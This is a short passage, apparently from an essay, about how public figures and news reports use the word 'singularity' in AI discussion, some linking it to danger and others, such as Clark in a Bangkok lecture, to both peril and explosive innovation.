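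There are many exceptions to this division, however. Six of the nine news reports above associate "singularity" with danger. Zvi used the word in the title of an attack on complacency. Huang rejected it without treating it as a threat or a promise. Clark did not keep to the division even within one lecture in Bangkok, where he mentioned the singularity alongside "potentially great peril" and, looking ahead to AI systems that could do AI research, hoped for "an explosive effect on innovation".
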